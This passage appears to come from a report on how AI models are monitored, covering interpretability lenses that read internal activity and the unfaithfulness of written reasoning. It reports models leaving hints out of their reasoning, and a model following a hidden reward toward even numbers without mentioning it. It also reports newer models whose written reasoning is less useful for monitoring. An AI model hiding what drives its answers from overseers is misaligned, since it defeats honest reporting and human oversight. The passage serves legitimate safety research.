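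Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a layer represents but doesn't put them into sentences. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that read their internal activity, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### A model's own written reasoning

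Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can read this explanation without special tools, but it often omits something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Newer models also omit influences. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In ten test sets, the internal descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5 percent of responses, but in seven of those sets the model's own text never mentioned any. The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better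 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
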